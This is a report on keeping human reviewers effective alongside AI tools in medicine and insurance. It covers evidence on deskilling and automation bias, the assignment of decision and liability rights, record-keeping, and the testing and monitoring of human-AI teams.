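During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

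Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI in about the three months before AI was introduced with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations in both periods.

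Other things changed between that autumn and winter. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautions against concluding that AI alone was the cause. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Workload is harder to rule out. The same doctors did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. Hurried or tired doctors may find fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

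A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
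| Later unaided examinations | While doctors still used AI on other days | After the AI system had gone |
| What counts as detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection before and after, experienced doctors | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
| Unaided detection before and after, inexperienced doctors | Not studied | 31.9%, then 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI system is gone. That would reassure a hospital that stops using its software, but most hospitals will keep theirs, and the Polish arrangement is closer to their situation. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning, and their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues mention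 a similar problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced.

Three of the researchers on the Polish study call it "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to published letters. They also point out that if doctors who use AI on some days become worse on days without it, a trial comparing the two kinds of day will exaggerate the benefit of AI, because part of the gap comes from worse unaided work.

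One of the letters, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, objects to the word "deskilling". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, such as to exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this "skill reallocation" unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills staff need when the AI system is absent, degraded or misleading. They compare the change to the use of calculators and autopilot. The comparison works less well for a reviewer whose job is to catch the software's mistakes, because she needs the skill it has taken over whenever the software is wrong.

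### Rejecting good advice

Staff can also trust an AI system too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the doctors who could use it. They suggest that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial didn't test these explanations. Campagner and colleagues use the term "detrimental self-reliance" for keeping a wrong answer even though the AI system has offered the right one, and associate it with anchoring on one's own judgement. The knee radiologists in their case study did this about five times as often as they switched to the right answer.

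The AI system brought no measurable gain for the experienced doctors in Norway, and irritation may have contributed to this. Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have been averse to the system. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, and false marks on the screen could be exhausting.

Measures against automation bias can make this worse. Suppose the insurer warns its assessor to be more sceptical, and she now catches 12 of the 16 errors a month instead of eight, but wrongly rejects 3% of the 1,584 correct decisions instead of 2%. The warning prevents four missed errors a month but adds about 16 wrong rejections, so it is worth having only if a missed error does at least four times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

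An experiment in which half the AI's advice is wrong can't reveal the harm of staff rejecting good advice, because general scepticism improves their results there. A countermeasure to over-reliance has to help staff tell good advice from bad, and an organisation that tries one should count the good advice staff reject as well as the errors they catch.

### What the reviewer sees, and when

The organisation can ask the reviewer to record her own answer before she sees the AI system's. This makes her examine the case herself and lets the organisation see whenever she changes her mind. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who read mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. Their reasons for changing a rating were split fairly evenly between the AI system highlighting something they had overlooked, trusting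 it more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI system. A supervisor could use such records to find a radiologist who has begun to take reassurance from the AI system without looking at the mammogram again.

There is less evidence that recording an answer first improves the final decision. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the model's answer scored slightly lower than those who used the model from the start. A person who has committed to an answer may also be slower to give it up. At 20 seconds a case, the extra step would take the assessor 27 minutes a day. An insurer that can't spare that time could require the step only for a random sample of cases and for the decisions that could do the most harm.

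Showing uncertainty has better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had trained in AI. They assessed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green signal. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

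The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which of them helped. It may also overstate how well the traffic light works, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than one they would have made themselves. If all four models share a mistake, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong answer and may be more likely to accept it than if she had seen no signal. A hospital could check this with its own software by counting how many real errors carried a green light.

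Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. One reason, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, is that many explanations are approximations that a separate method computes after the prediction. They don't reproduce how the system reached its answer, and different methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. If such an explanation is persuasive, it may make the reviewer more confident without helping her judge whether the recommendation is correct.

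Some explanations help. Radiologists have diagnosed cases more accurately when GPT-4 set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave a bare diagnosis or a list of possibilities. An explanation probably helps if it makes the answer easier to check, since people defer more to a system when its output is hard to verify. If a recommendation to refuse a claim links to the relevant policy clause and the line in the repair bill, an assessor can check it in seconds. If it consists of three fluent paragraphs, she may have to assess the whole claim again. But the National Academies point out that a more transparent system helps only once a person's attention is on it, so even good links don't help an assessor who has stopped looking at them.

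### Planted errors and limits on workload

The insurer could keep the assessor looking for errors by planting some in her queue, using old claims with known answers. One planted error per 100 decisions would double the number she sees and add only 1% to her work. The insurer could also measure how many errors she misses, which it can't do from her ordinary work.

That measurement is rough for one person. If she catches eight of 16 planted errors in a month, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. If ten assessors together catch 80 of 160, the plausible range for the group is about 42% to 58%. The insurer should therefore use a month's results to judge its arrangements, and wait much longer before judging a person.

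None of the experiments described here tested whether planted errors keep people alert in daily work. Assessors might only learn to recognise the planted errors, especially if these are cruder than the real ones. Planted errors should imitate mistakes the system has actually made, and the insurer has to remove them before anyone pays or refuses a claim because of them.

The evidence for limiting workload is also indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists fatigue, interruption and heavy caseloads among the things that reduce vigilance, and the extra colonoscopies in Poland show that workload can easily change when an AI system is introduced. No trial cited here compared reviewers with different workload limits. A cap is also the most expensive of these measures. If the insurer lowered each assessor's daily number of decisions from 80 to 60, it would need a third more assessors to handle the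 same claims.

It could first try protecting her from interruption, which costs less. If it does set a cap, it should base the cap on how long a proper check takes, and recalculate it whenever the AI system takes over more of the simple claims.

### Practice and training

Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that regular unaided work helps staff keep their skills. The National Academies cite experiments in which alternating manual work with automation kept people more engaged, improved the combined performance of people and automation, and helped people retain their skills. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off practice" in routine work or simulation, with separate audits of staff performance with and without the AI system.

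The Polish result complicates this advice. After they got the AI system, those doctors still did 648 of the 1,382 counted examinations without it, which is far more unaided practice than most organisations would schedule. If AI did cause the fall in detection, practice on nearly half of the cases did not prevent it. Perhaps the doctors had learned to wait for the AI's marks. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on, and this habit could persist when it is off. If so, practice might work only if someone tells doctors afterwards what they missed.

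Patients who have a colonoscopy on a day when staff practise without AI may also lose its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. The radiologist can practise more easily because a scan can wait. She can read some scans without the outlines, record her answer, and then see the software's result before she signs the report. This gives her practice and feedback, and the patient still benefits from both her reading and the software's.

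General courses on AI are not enough to keep staff judgement independent. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning how language models work and how to evaluate their output, yet wrong advice still lowered their scores considerably. The course may have reduced the effect somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Training on a particular system's known failures is a different exercise that none of these trials tested, but it takes few enough resources to try anyway. The hospital could collect scans that its software has misread, mix them with similar scans that it read correctly, and have the radiologist decide for each one whether to follow the software. The correct readings matter as much as the errors, because without them she would learn only to distrust the software. After an update, the hospital would have to check which of the old failures still occur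 and replace the scans that the software no longer misreads.

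## Assigning authority and responsibility for decisions

Even well-trained reviewers will approve some wrong answers, so an organisation must settle in advance who may make each decision and who answers for it. "Keeping a human in charge" can mean four separate things: making the decision, being able to override it or stop the system, signing it, and being liable to compensate anyone it harms.

At the hypothetical hospital, the power to decide, the power to override or stop the system, and liability for mistakes may fall to different parties. The radiologist signs every report, but if she has half a minute for each scan and nearly always follows the software's score, the score in effect determines many of the decisions. She can override a score, but only the head of department can switch the software off. If a cancer is missed, the patient might sue her, the hospital or the software company.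 Laws tend to settle only part of this. For example, California's insurance law specifies who decides, and the EU's AI Act deals mainly with who can override or stop the system.

### An insurer's decision rights, worked through

The hypothetical insurance company could set out all four in one table. Suppose it handles home damage claims and has ten assessors, who each review 80 of the AI system's proposals a day. The system also pays small claims by itself.

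| Situation | Who decides | Who may override or stop | Who signs | Who is liable to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying up to $1,000 | AI system | Any assessor, until the money leaves the next morning | Nobody; the log gives the software version | Insurer |
| Paying more than $1,000 | Assessor | Team leader | Assessor | Insurer |
| Refusing or reducing a claim | Assessor, who records her own answer before seeing the system's | Team leader, or the appeals officer if the customer complains | Assessor | Insurer |
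| Assessor and AI system disagree | A second assessor, who judges the file before seeing either answer | Team leader | Second assessor | Insurer |
| Assessor can't decide and escalates | Senior assessor, within two working days | Head of claims | Senior assessor | Insurer |
| AI system is down | Assessors, from the written manual | Head of claims, who decides when to restart | Assessor | Insurer, which may recover costs from the supplier if the contract allows |
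| The same error turns up in several claims | Any assessor may suspend the system for that type of claim | Head of claims, who alone may restart it | Head of claims | Insurer, which may have a claim against the supplier if the software was defective |

The last column hardly varies because the customer's contract is with the insurer. The insurer can discipline a careless assessor, but the customer would normally have no reason to sue her. A patient, by contrast, can sue a doctor personally for negligence.

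Nobody signs the small payments because nobody looks at them. An assessor's name on those files would falsely indicate that she had reviewed them, and would make her take the blame for decisions she never saw.

The rule on disagreements follows from the assessor's error rates. In a month when her attention slips, she catches eight of the 16 errors in 1,600 proposals and wrongly rejects about 32 correct ones. She and the software therefore disagree about 40 times, and the software is right in 32 of those cases. Most of her overrides would introduce errors if she had the final say, but there would be no point in employing her if the software's proposal always stood. Ten assessors would produce about 400 disagreements a month, or 20 a working day. At 15 minutes each, a second opinion on all of them would take five hours of one person's day.

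Staff also need a plan for software outages. If an assessor takes 20 minutes over each claim without the software, she completes 24 in an eight-hour day instead of 80, and the ten assessors together fall 560 claims further behind every day. The manual should specify which claims to handle first, such as those from families who can't live in their homes.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares some human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator of a complex system takes the moral and legal blame for a failure she had limited control over, and this protects the technology. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators there made serious mistakes, but a light on their control panel showed only that the system had signalled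 a valve to close, when the valve was stuck open.

The fatal Uber crash of 2018, for which investigators faulted both the operator and the company, partly fits this description. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. However, she was partly at fault because she had been looking at her phone, and Uber did reach a settlement with the victim's family. Cases like these show that the person closest to an accident can end up with the blame, but a few famous accidents aren't enough to establish how often this happens.

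Tom Lawton and colleagues applied a similar argument to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024). In the usual arrangement, an AI system makes a recommendation and a clinician has the final say. Her role may shrink to a "sanity check" on the software, yet she is still legally responsible for the decision. She then absorbs liability for the software's errors as a heat sink absorbs heat from a computer chip.

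The argument depends on how easily a patient or clinician can recover damages from the developer. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, analysed 51 legal cases about physical injuries involving software or AI and concluded that software developers are hard to hold liable under traditional product rules because software is intangible and opaque. In 2026 the law firm Hogan Lovells still found little case law on who owes a duty of care, how to prove causation, or how to divide liability when an AI tool is involved (*AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*). A patient's claim against the developer is therefore less certain than the familiar claim against the doctor.

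The main reply is that somebody has to answer to the patient, and the doctor is the only party the patient has met. One speaker at a medical panel, quoted in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, said that doctors who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". A doctor can explain what happened, correct the treatment and lose her licence if she was careless. If responsibility were spread across a developer, a hospital and a doctor, each could blame the others while the patient went without an explanation or compensation. Comité de Bioética's *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026), a joint opinion from Portugal, Spain and Italy, also treats liability as a protection for individuals, especially the most vulnerable.

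This is a good reason to name a professional, but it doesn't follow that she should bear the cost. The hospital could name the radiologist as the person who explains the decision to the patient and puts it right, but pay the compensation itself and then try to recover the money from the supplier. The patient would still have one person to turn to, and the loss would fall on organisations that can change the software or the time allowed for each scan. The reply is weakest when the professional contributes only a name on a form.

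### The Cigna claims reviews

The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Cigna, a large US health insurer. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in March 2023 on a system called PXDX, which compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. When they didn't match, a company doctor could sign the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to the internal records that ProPublica cited, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

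Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It denied that the system uses AI and described it as simple sorting technology that checks codes for common, low-cost procedures and helps the company pay doctors faster. It also pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. However, a patient whose claim is denied may have to pay the bill.

If the allegation is correct, the doctors signed decisions already made by the software and the people who wrote its list of accepted procedures. Cigna defends the denials as a matter of matching codes. If so, 1.2 seconds might be enough, but a doctor's signature would add nothing. If each denial instead required a judgement about whether a patient needed a test, a doctor had to make it, and 1.2 seconds was far too short.

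Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed, including the argument that the insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. The judge did not decide whether the patients' allegations were true.

Members of the House of Representatives have since proposed barring AI from making medical-necessity denials, according to ExecutiveGov. A ban limited to AI might not cover a system like Cigna's, if the company's description of it is right. Like California's rule, the ban also couldn't guarantee a careful review, so the insurer in the worked example requires the assessor to record her own answer before every refusal.

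### How jurors judge a clinician who disagreed with the AI

Two US experiments suggest that a clinician takes a legal risk when she overrules an AI system. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and, if so, whether the AI had found the problem. The table gives the approximate share of participants who sided with the patient.

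| Missed condition | No AI | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged her more harshly when the AI had been right. They were not clearly more lenient when the AI had made the mistake too. In the brain bleed case, participants were more lenient when they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. This effect was smaller in the lung cancer case and could have been due to chance.

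In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how 2,000 adults judged doctors' treatment decisions. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor more favourably if she accepted the advice than if she rejected it. She gained no similar protection from rejecting an unusual recommendation and giving standard care instead.

The experiments measured the first reactions of people reading alone, whereas real jurors hear experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, and many claims never reach a jury. But a doctor who expects jurors to react as the participants did has a reason to follow the AI's advice even when she disagrees with it, which would undo much of the effort to keep her judgement independent.

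Hindsight can make a reasonable decision to overrule software look negligent. Suppose software flags 200 of 1,000 scans and only 20 of those show cancer (invented figures). A radiologist who dismissed every flag would be right nine times out of ten, but a jury would hear only about a case she got wrong. Her lawyer would need to show the jury how often the software raises false alarms, so the hospital has to keep a record of them.

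### What providers and developers want

In October 2026, during the FDA's consultation on generative AI, groups representing doctors and health care organisations asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

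The argument is strong for faults that only the developer can find, such as a gap in the training data or an update that changes the answers. It is weaker for the conditions that a hospital sets. A developer can't know that the radiologist has half a minute for each scan unless the hospital tells it.

The FDA can also give the groups only part of what they want. It can require a manufacturer to test and monitor a device, but courts decide who pays for an injury. Stricter federal review may even protect developers from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that approval through the FDA's most demanding procedure blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. The 510(k) procedure, which most AI devices have used, generally gives much less protection.

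The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, has proposed a more detailed division. Its framework of 13 October would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). By that test, the hospital would bear much of the responsibility for the radiologist's rushed decisions because it controls her time. A supplier that knew its software failed on scarred lungs and didn't warn the hospital would also be partly responsible.

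The AMA followed this with a brief on liability on 29 October. It warned that doctors could be blamed for AI systems they can't properly oversee or overrule, and that patients might be unable to recover damages for defective systems, according to the November issue of *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also objects to certain indemnification clauses in suppliers' contracts. An indemnification clause commits one party to covering the other's losses, so a hospital that signs one in the supplier's favour may end up paying for the supplier's mistakes, whatever its own table of decision rights specifies.

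On 9 November the AMA adopted a further policy, described in NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA will seek laws that protect doctors from liability when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline its advice, and it wants sellers and makers to be liable for defective products. Protecting doctors in this way would remove their incentive to follow AI advice just to avoid being sued. But without exceptions, it could leave a patient with nobody to sue. Suppose the software correctly flags a cancer and a doctor dismisses the flag without looking. The software wasn't defective, and the law would protect the doctor. A narrower rule could protect only doctors who can show that they considered the advice and had a reason to reject it.

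Developers have concentrated on access to the market. Companies that make AI agents for health care are lobbying for a national licence to avoid following different rules in each state, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce proposes taking a qualified human reviewer into account when rating a device's risk, which could favour developers in two ways. A reviewer would reduce the evidence developers have to produce before sale and, under present liability law, would be easier to sue than the developer afterwards.

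Congress has several proposals on AI liability before it. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal law for defective design or failure to warn, according to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*. A separate draft from March 2026 would let courts treat an organisation as a developer if it "substantially" modifies a system, so a hospital that retrains its scan software might take on the supplier's liability. Senator Cassidy's draft bill would only set up a public meeting to recommend how to divide liability. A hospital signing a contract now can't count on any of these becoming law.

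### What a record must contain to show judgement

The organisation needs evidence of what a reviewer did. The FDA indicated what it finds unconvincing in a warning letter of 18 September 2026, in a case that didn't involve AI. A pharmacy was making its own versions of approved drugs, and each order needed a prescriber's statement of why that patient required one. Some statements used identical wording, as if the prescribers had picked them from a menu. The FDA wrote that such menus call the individual nature of the judgement into question, as quoted in the October issue of Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). A drop-down box labelled "AI recommendation reviewed and accepted" has the same weakness.

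For each refusal, disagreement or escalation, the invented insurer's record should contain:

- the documents and the AI output that the assessor had in front of her, with the software version;
- her own answer from before she saw the output, and the time she gave it;
- the final decision, and whether it differs from either answer;
- a reason in her own words that refers to a fact in this claim;
- her authority to decide otherwise, and anyone she consulted;
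- the result of any later appeal.

The written reason is the hardest part to fake in bulk. "Agree with recommendation" could go on any file, but "The plumber dates the leak to March, and the policy began on 2 April" shows that someone read the plumber's report and the policy. At 30 seconds each, writing reasons for 80 claims would add 40 minutes to the day, so the insurer doesn't require them for routine payments.

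Decision times are useful mainly for showing that an assessor didn't review a claim properly. A decision made in 1.2 seconds is too fast for her to have read the file, but she could leave the file on screen for five minutes without reading it. A generative tool could also write plausible reasons for her, so the insurer should compare records across many claims. If she never disagrees with the software and misses most planted errors, her well-written reasons are weak evidence that she reviewed the claims.

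The supplier has its own interest in what the record contains. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine how liability depends on the record and how developers can design that record along with the medical advice. For example, a supplier could set its software to show a warning on every doubtful scan. Whenever the radiologist then missed a cancer, the log would show that she had ignored a warning. The hospital should therefore decide for itself what the log contains, and record the number of false warnings alongside the warnings she dismissed.

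## Testing the team before use and monitoring it afterwards

Good records can show how the radiologist reached each decision, but the hospital has to test beforehand whether she and the software will miss fewer cancers together. It then has to keep checking, because its patients, the software and her habits will change.

### Why an accurate model is not enough

Developers usually report how accurate their models were on stored cases. The National Academies describe a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Beede and colleagues studied the clinics and found that several causes lay in local working conditions and became apparent only in the field.

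Even when a model works as well in the clinic as in the laboratory, the team's results also depend on how staff respond to its output. Suppose software flags 90 of 100 cancers, which its developer would report as 90% sensitivity. If the radiologist dismisses ten of those flags and finds three of the ten cancers that the software missed, the team finds 83. If she dismisses only two and finds five of the missed cancers, the team finds 93.

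### Four ways to test the team

A hospital can start with shadow deployment, which changes nothing for patients and lets the hospital measure local results, since published figures may not predict them. In the studies covered by *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, AI systems cleared between 15% and 99.8% of X-rays, depending largely on how the researchers chose the cases.

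Blinded evaluations provide similar information. *Can AI help skin cancer pathways maintain high sensitivity* (2026), a post by the supplier DermEngine, reports one in which the company's software assessed 1,024 skin lesions in the NHS and identified 296 of 298 cancers. The result is impressive, but the evaluation, like shadow deployment, tested only the software.

Shadow deployment can also leave it unknown whether the software or the radiologist was right. If the software flags a scan that the radiologist has cleared, nobody orders a biopsy. The hospital should therefore have a doctor outside the reading team review strongly flagged scans soon after the radiologist signs her report. This also protects patients if the radiologist missed something.

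To measure the software's effect on staff, researchers use a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several readers judge the same past cases with and without the software. In the crossover version, half the readers start with the software and half without it. They swap after a washout, a break that usually lasts several weeks so that readers forget the cases. Ten radiologists reading 200 scans twice would produce 4,000 readings, and the hospital could compare each radiologist's aided and unaided answers. The analysis has to allow for chance in the choice of both readers and cases, because the hospital wants the results to apply to other radiologists and patients.

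The hospital should also score the software alone on the same scans, to test for synergy as well as augmentation. The study's main weakness is that it is artificial. Two hundred ordinary screening scans might include only two cancers, so researchers add many more. Readers therefore expect to find disease. They also know that a mistake will harm nobody. The study is also too short to show whether readers become less vigilant after a year.

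Simulation lets a hospital test situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as an outage or the AI system outlining the wrong spot with high confidence. The National Academies recommend research on testing teams at and beyond the limits of the AI system's competence. They cite a method by Gorman and colleagues that measures how the people and machines in a system interact before, during and after a disturbance. Their committee found such methods promising but not yet validated. A simulation can include only the failures that somebody thought of, and participants usually expect something to go wrong.

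In a randomised trial, researchers give the software to some patients, staff or clinics, chosen at random, and compare their results with those of the rest. The Hospitalist reported on a Dutch trial with nearly 20,000 members of a health insurance plan. People with free access to an AI skin app were no more likely to be diagnosed with skin cancer over a year than people without it, but they made more visits to doctors about benign lesions. A test of the app's accuracy could not have shown this, because the results depended on what people did with the app's answers.

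Trials also have limits. Even MASAI, with more than 100,000 women, left considerable uncertainty about interval cancers. The supplier may have replaced the tested version by the time the results appear. The Polish colonoscopy researchers also warned that a trial in which the same doctors work both with and without AI may exaggerate the AI's benefit.

### What to measure

The main results are the team's sensitivity and specificity. To find out why they are good or bad, the hospital should have the radiologist record her own answer before seeing the AI's advice, then count how often the advice changes a wrong answer to a right one and how often it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

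Take the earlier example of 1,000 scans, in which the radiologist alone is right on 850, the software on 900, and their errors are independent. Suppose she now sees the software's answers and makes these changes:

| | Scans | She switches to the software's answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was wrong, software right | 135 | 45 | 45 wrong-to-right changes |
| She was right, software wrong | 85 | 10 | 10 right-to-wrong changes |

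The team is right on 885 scans, more than the radiologist alone but fewer than the software alone. She switches from a correct answer to the software's wrong one ten times but rejects its correct advice 90 times, so a warning about automation bias would address the smaller problem.

The hospital should also measure the time per case, from opening the scan to signing the report, including time spent dealing with software faults. A lower average may be a benefit or a sign of careless reading, so the hospital should consider it alongside the error counts.

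The override rate is the share of the AI system's answers that staff reject. It is easy to collect and easy to misread, as these two invented hospitals show:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Software's errors | 20 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 18 | 15 |
| Correct answers she wrongly rejects | 2 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors left after review | 4 | 90 |

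Hospital A has good software and an attentive reviewer, while Hospital B has a reviewer who misses most errors. A manager could tell them apart by having someone independently re-read 100 cases in which the reviewer accepted the software's answer. This would reveal about nine errors on average at Hospital B and usually none at Hospital A. Planting errors for the reviewers to catch would also show the difference.

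### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to show that its team misses fewer than 5% of true cases. If the team's miss rate were 5%, its chance of finding all of *n* true cases would be 0.95ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5% when *n* is 59 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). A team that finds 59 out of 59 true cases has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below 5%.

At a prevalence of 1%, the hospital needs about 5,900 scans to get 59 true cases. If it reads 500 scans a month, that takes about a year. It also has to follow up the patients it cleared, or it won't know whether it missed any cases.

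EADV's *AI software shows significant improvement in skin cancer detection, new study shows* (2023), a press release from a European dermatology society, reports that the latest version of an AI system identified 59 of 59 melanomas, the most serious form of skin cancer, for a detection rate of 100%. This result makes a miss rate above 5% unlikely, but software that misses 4% of melanomas would still have about a 9% chance of identifying all 59.

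Fifty-nine true cases is also the bare minimum. A good team that misses 2% of true cases would catch all 59 only about 30% of the time. The hospital could get the same assurance by planning for 181 true cases and allowing up to four misses. The good team would then pass about 70% of the time, but at 1% prevalence the test would need 18,100 cases in total.

### Auditing the cases that nobody reads

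Monitoring is even harder when true cases are rare. In the invented service with 10,000 cases a month, the AI system clears 6,000, including three true cases. If staff audit a random 300 of the 6,000 and recognise every true case they see, they find an average of 0.15 a month (3 × 300 ÷ 6,000), or about one every seven months.

A random audit of this size can reveal a disastrous rise in wrongly cleared cases, but it can't reliably detect a doubling. If the number of wrongly cleared cases doubles to six, the audit finds an average of 0.30 a month, or 3.6 a year instead of 1.8. If the service raised the alarm on finding four in a year, it would have about an 11% chance of a false alarm in a normal year and would miss the doubling about half the time.

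The service has several better options:

- **Audit the doubtful cases.** Staff could read the 300 cleared cases with the highest scores. If those include one of the three true cases, the audit finds one a month, almost seven times as many as a random sample. It won't find cancers that the software scored as clearly healthy, so the service should keep a small random audit too.
- **Follow patients.** The service can check cancer registries and later visits for people it cleared. This can find cancers the audit missed, but perhaps a year or two late.
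- **Rerun known cases.** A fixed set of several hundred past cancers will show at once whether a software change has made the system worse on those cases. It won't reveal a change in the patients.
- **Watch the common events.** With 10,000 cases a month, a rise in the share cleared from 60% to 62% would almost never happen by chance. The cause might be harmless, but staff would know to look for one.
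- **Pool the results.** Twenty similar services with the same audit would together find about three true cases a month, and six if the error rate doubled everywhere.

The National Academies also recommend a repository where users and supervisors can record unexpected behaviour by the AI system. A radiologist may notice that the outlines look odd on images from one scanner long before the problem shows up in any count.

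### Tracing failures through both decision loops

Counting errors tells the hospital that something has gone wrong, but it would be better to anticipate the likely failures. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to do this during design. They treat the person and the AI system as two linked loops. Each observes the situation, orients itself by making sense of what it has observed, decides and acts, possibly at a very different speed from the other. The analysis has five steps:

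1. Draw the activities of the person and the AI system in parallel lanes.
2. Mark every point where something passes from one to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each point.
4. Make those failures specific to the job.
5. Trace the causes of each failure backwards and its effects forwards.

For the third step, Larwood and colleagues suggest looking at each exchange in two ways. The first is to ask whether the person uses the output as its designer intended, misuses it, abuses it or ignores it. The second is to ask six questions about the machine, shown here with invented examples from the radiologist's software:

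| Property | Question | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | It misses one cancer in ten |
| Bias | Do the bad outputs follow a pattern? | Most misses are in scarred lungs |
| Variability | Does the same input give the same output? | Two drafts of one report differ |
| Stability | Can a small change in the input change the output greatly? | A slight movement by the patient turns "clear" into "suspicious" |
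| Uncertainty | Does the system take account of doubt and report it? | A blurred scan gets an equally firm score |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually at the edge of the intended use? | It fails abruptly on images from a new scanner |

The worked example is an imaginary airport where an AI system recommends an order for aircraft to land. It is based on an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a busy controller missed a chance to land it sooner. Suppose the controller can't understand the recommendation in time. The possible effects, tracing forwards, are that she learns to ignore the system or accepts its recommendations without understanding them. The possible causes, tracing backwards, are unusual data or an order that keeps changing in response to small changes in the input.

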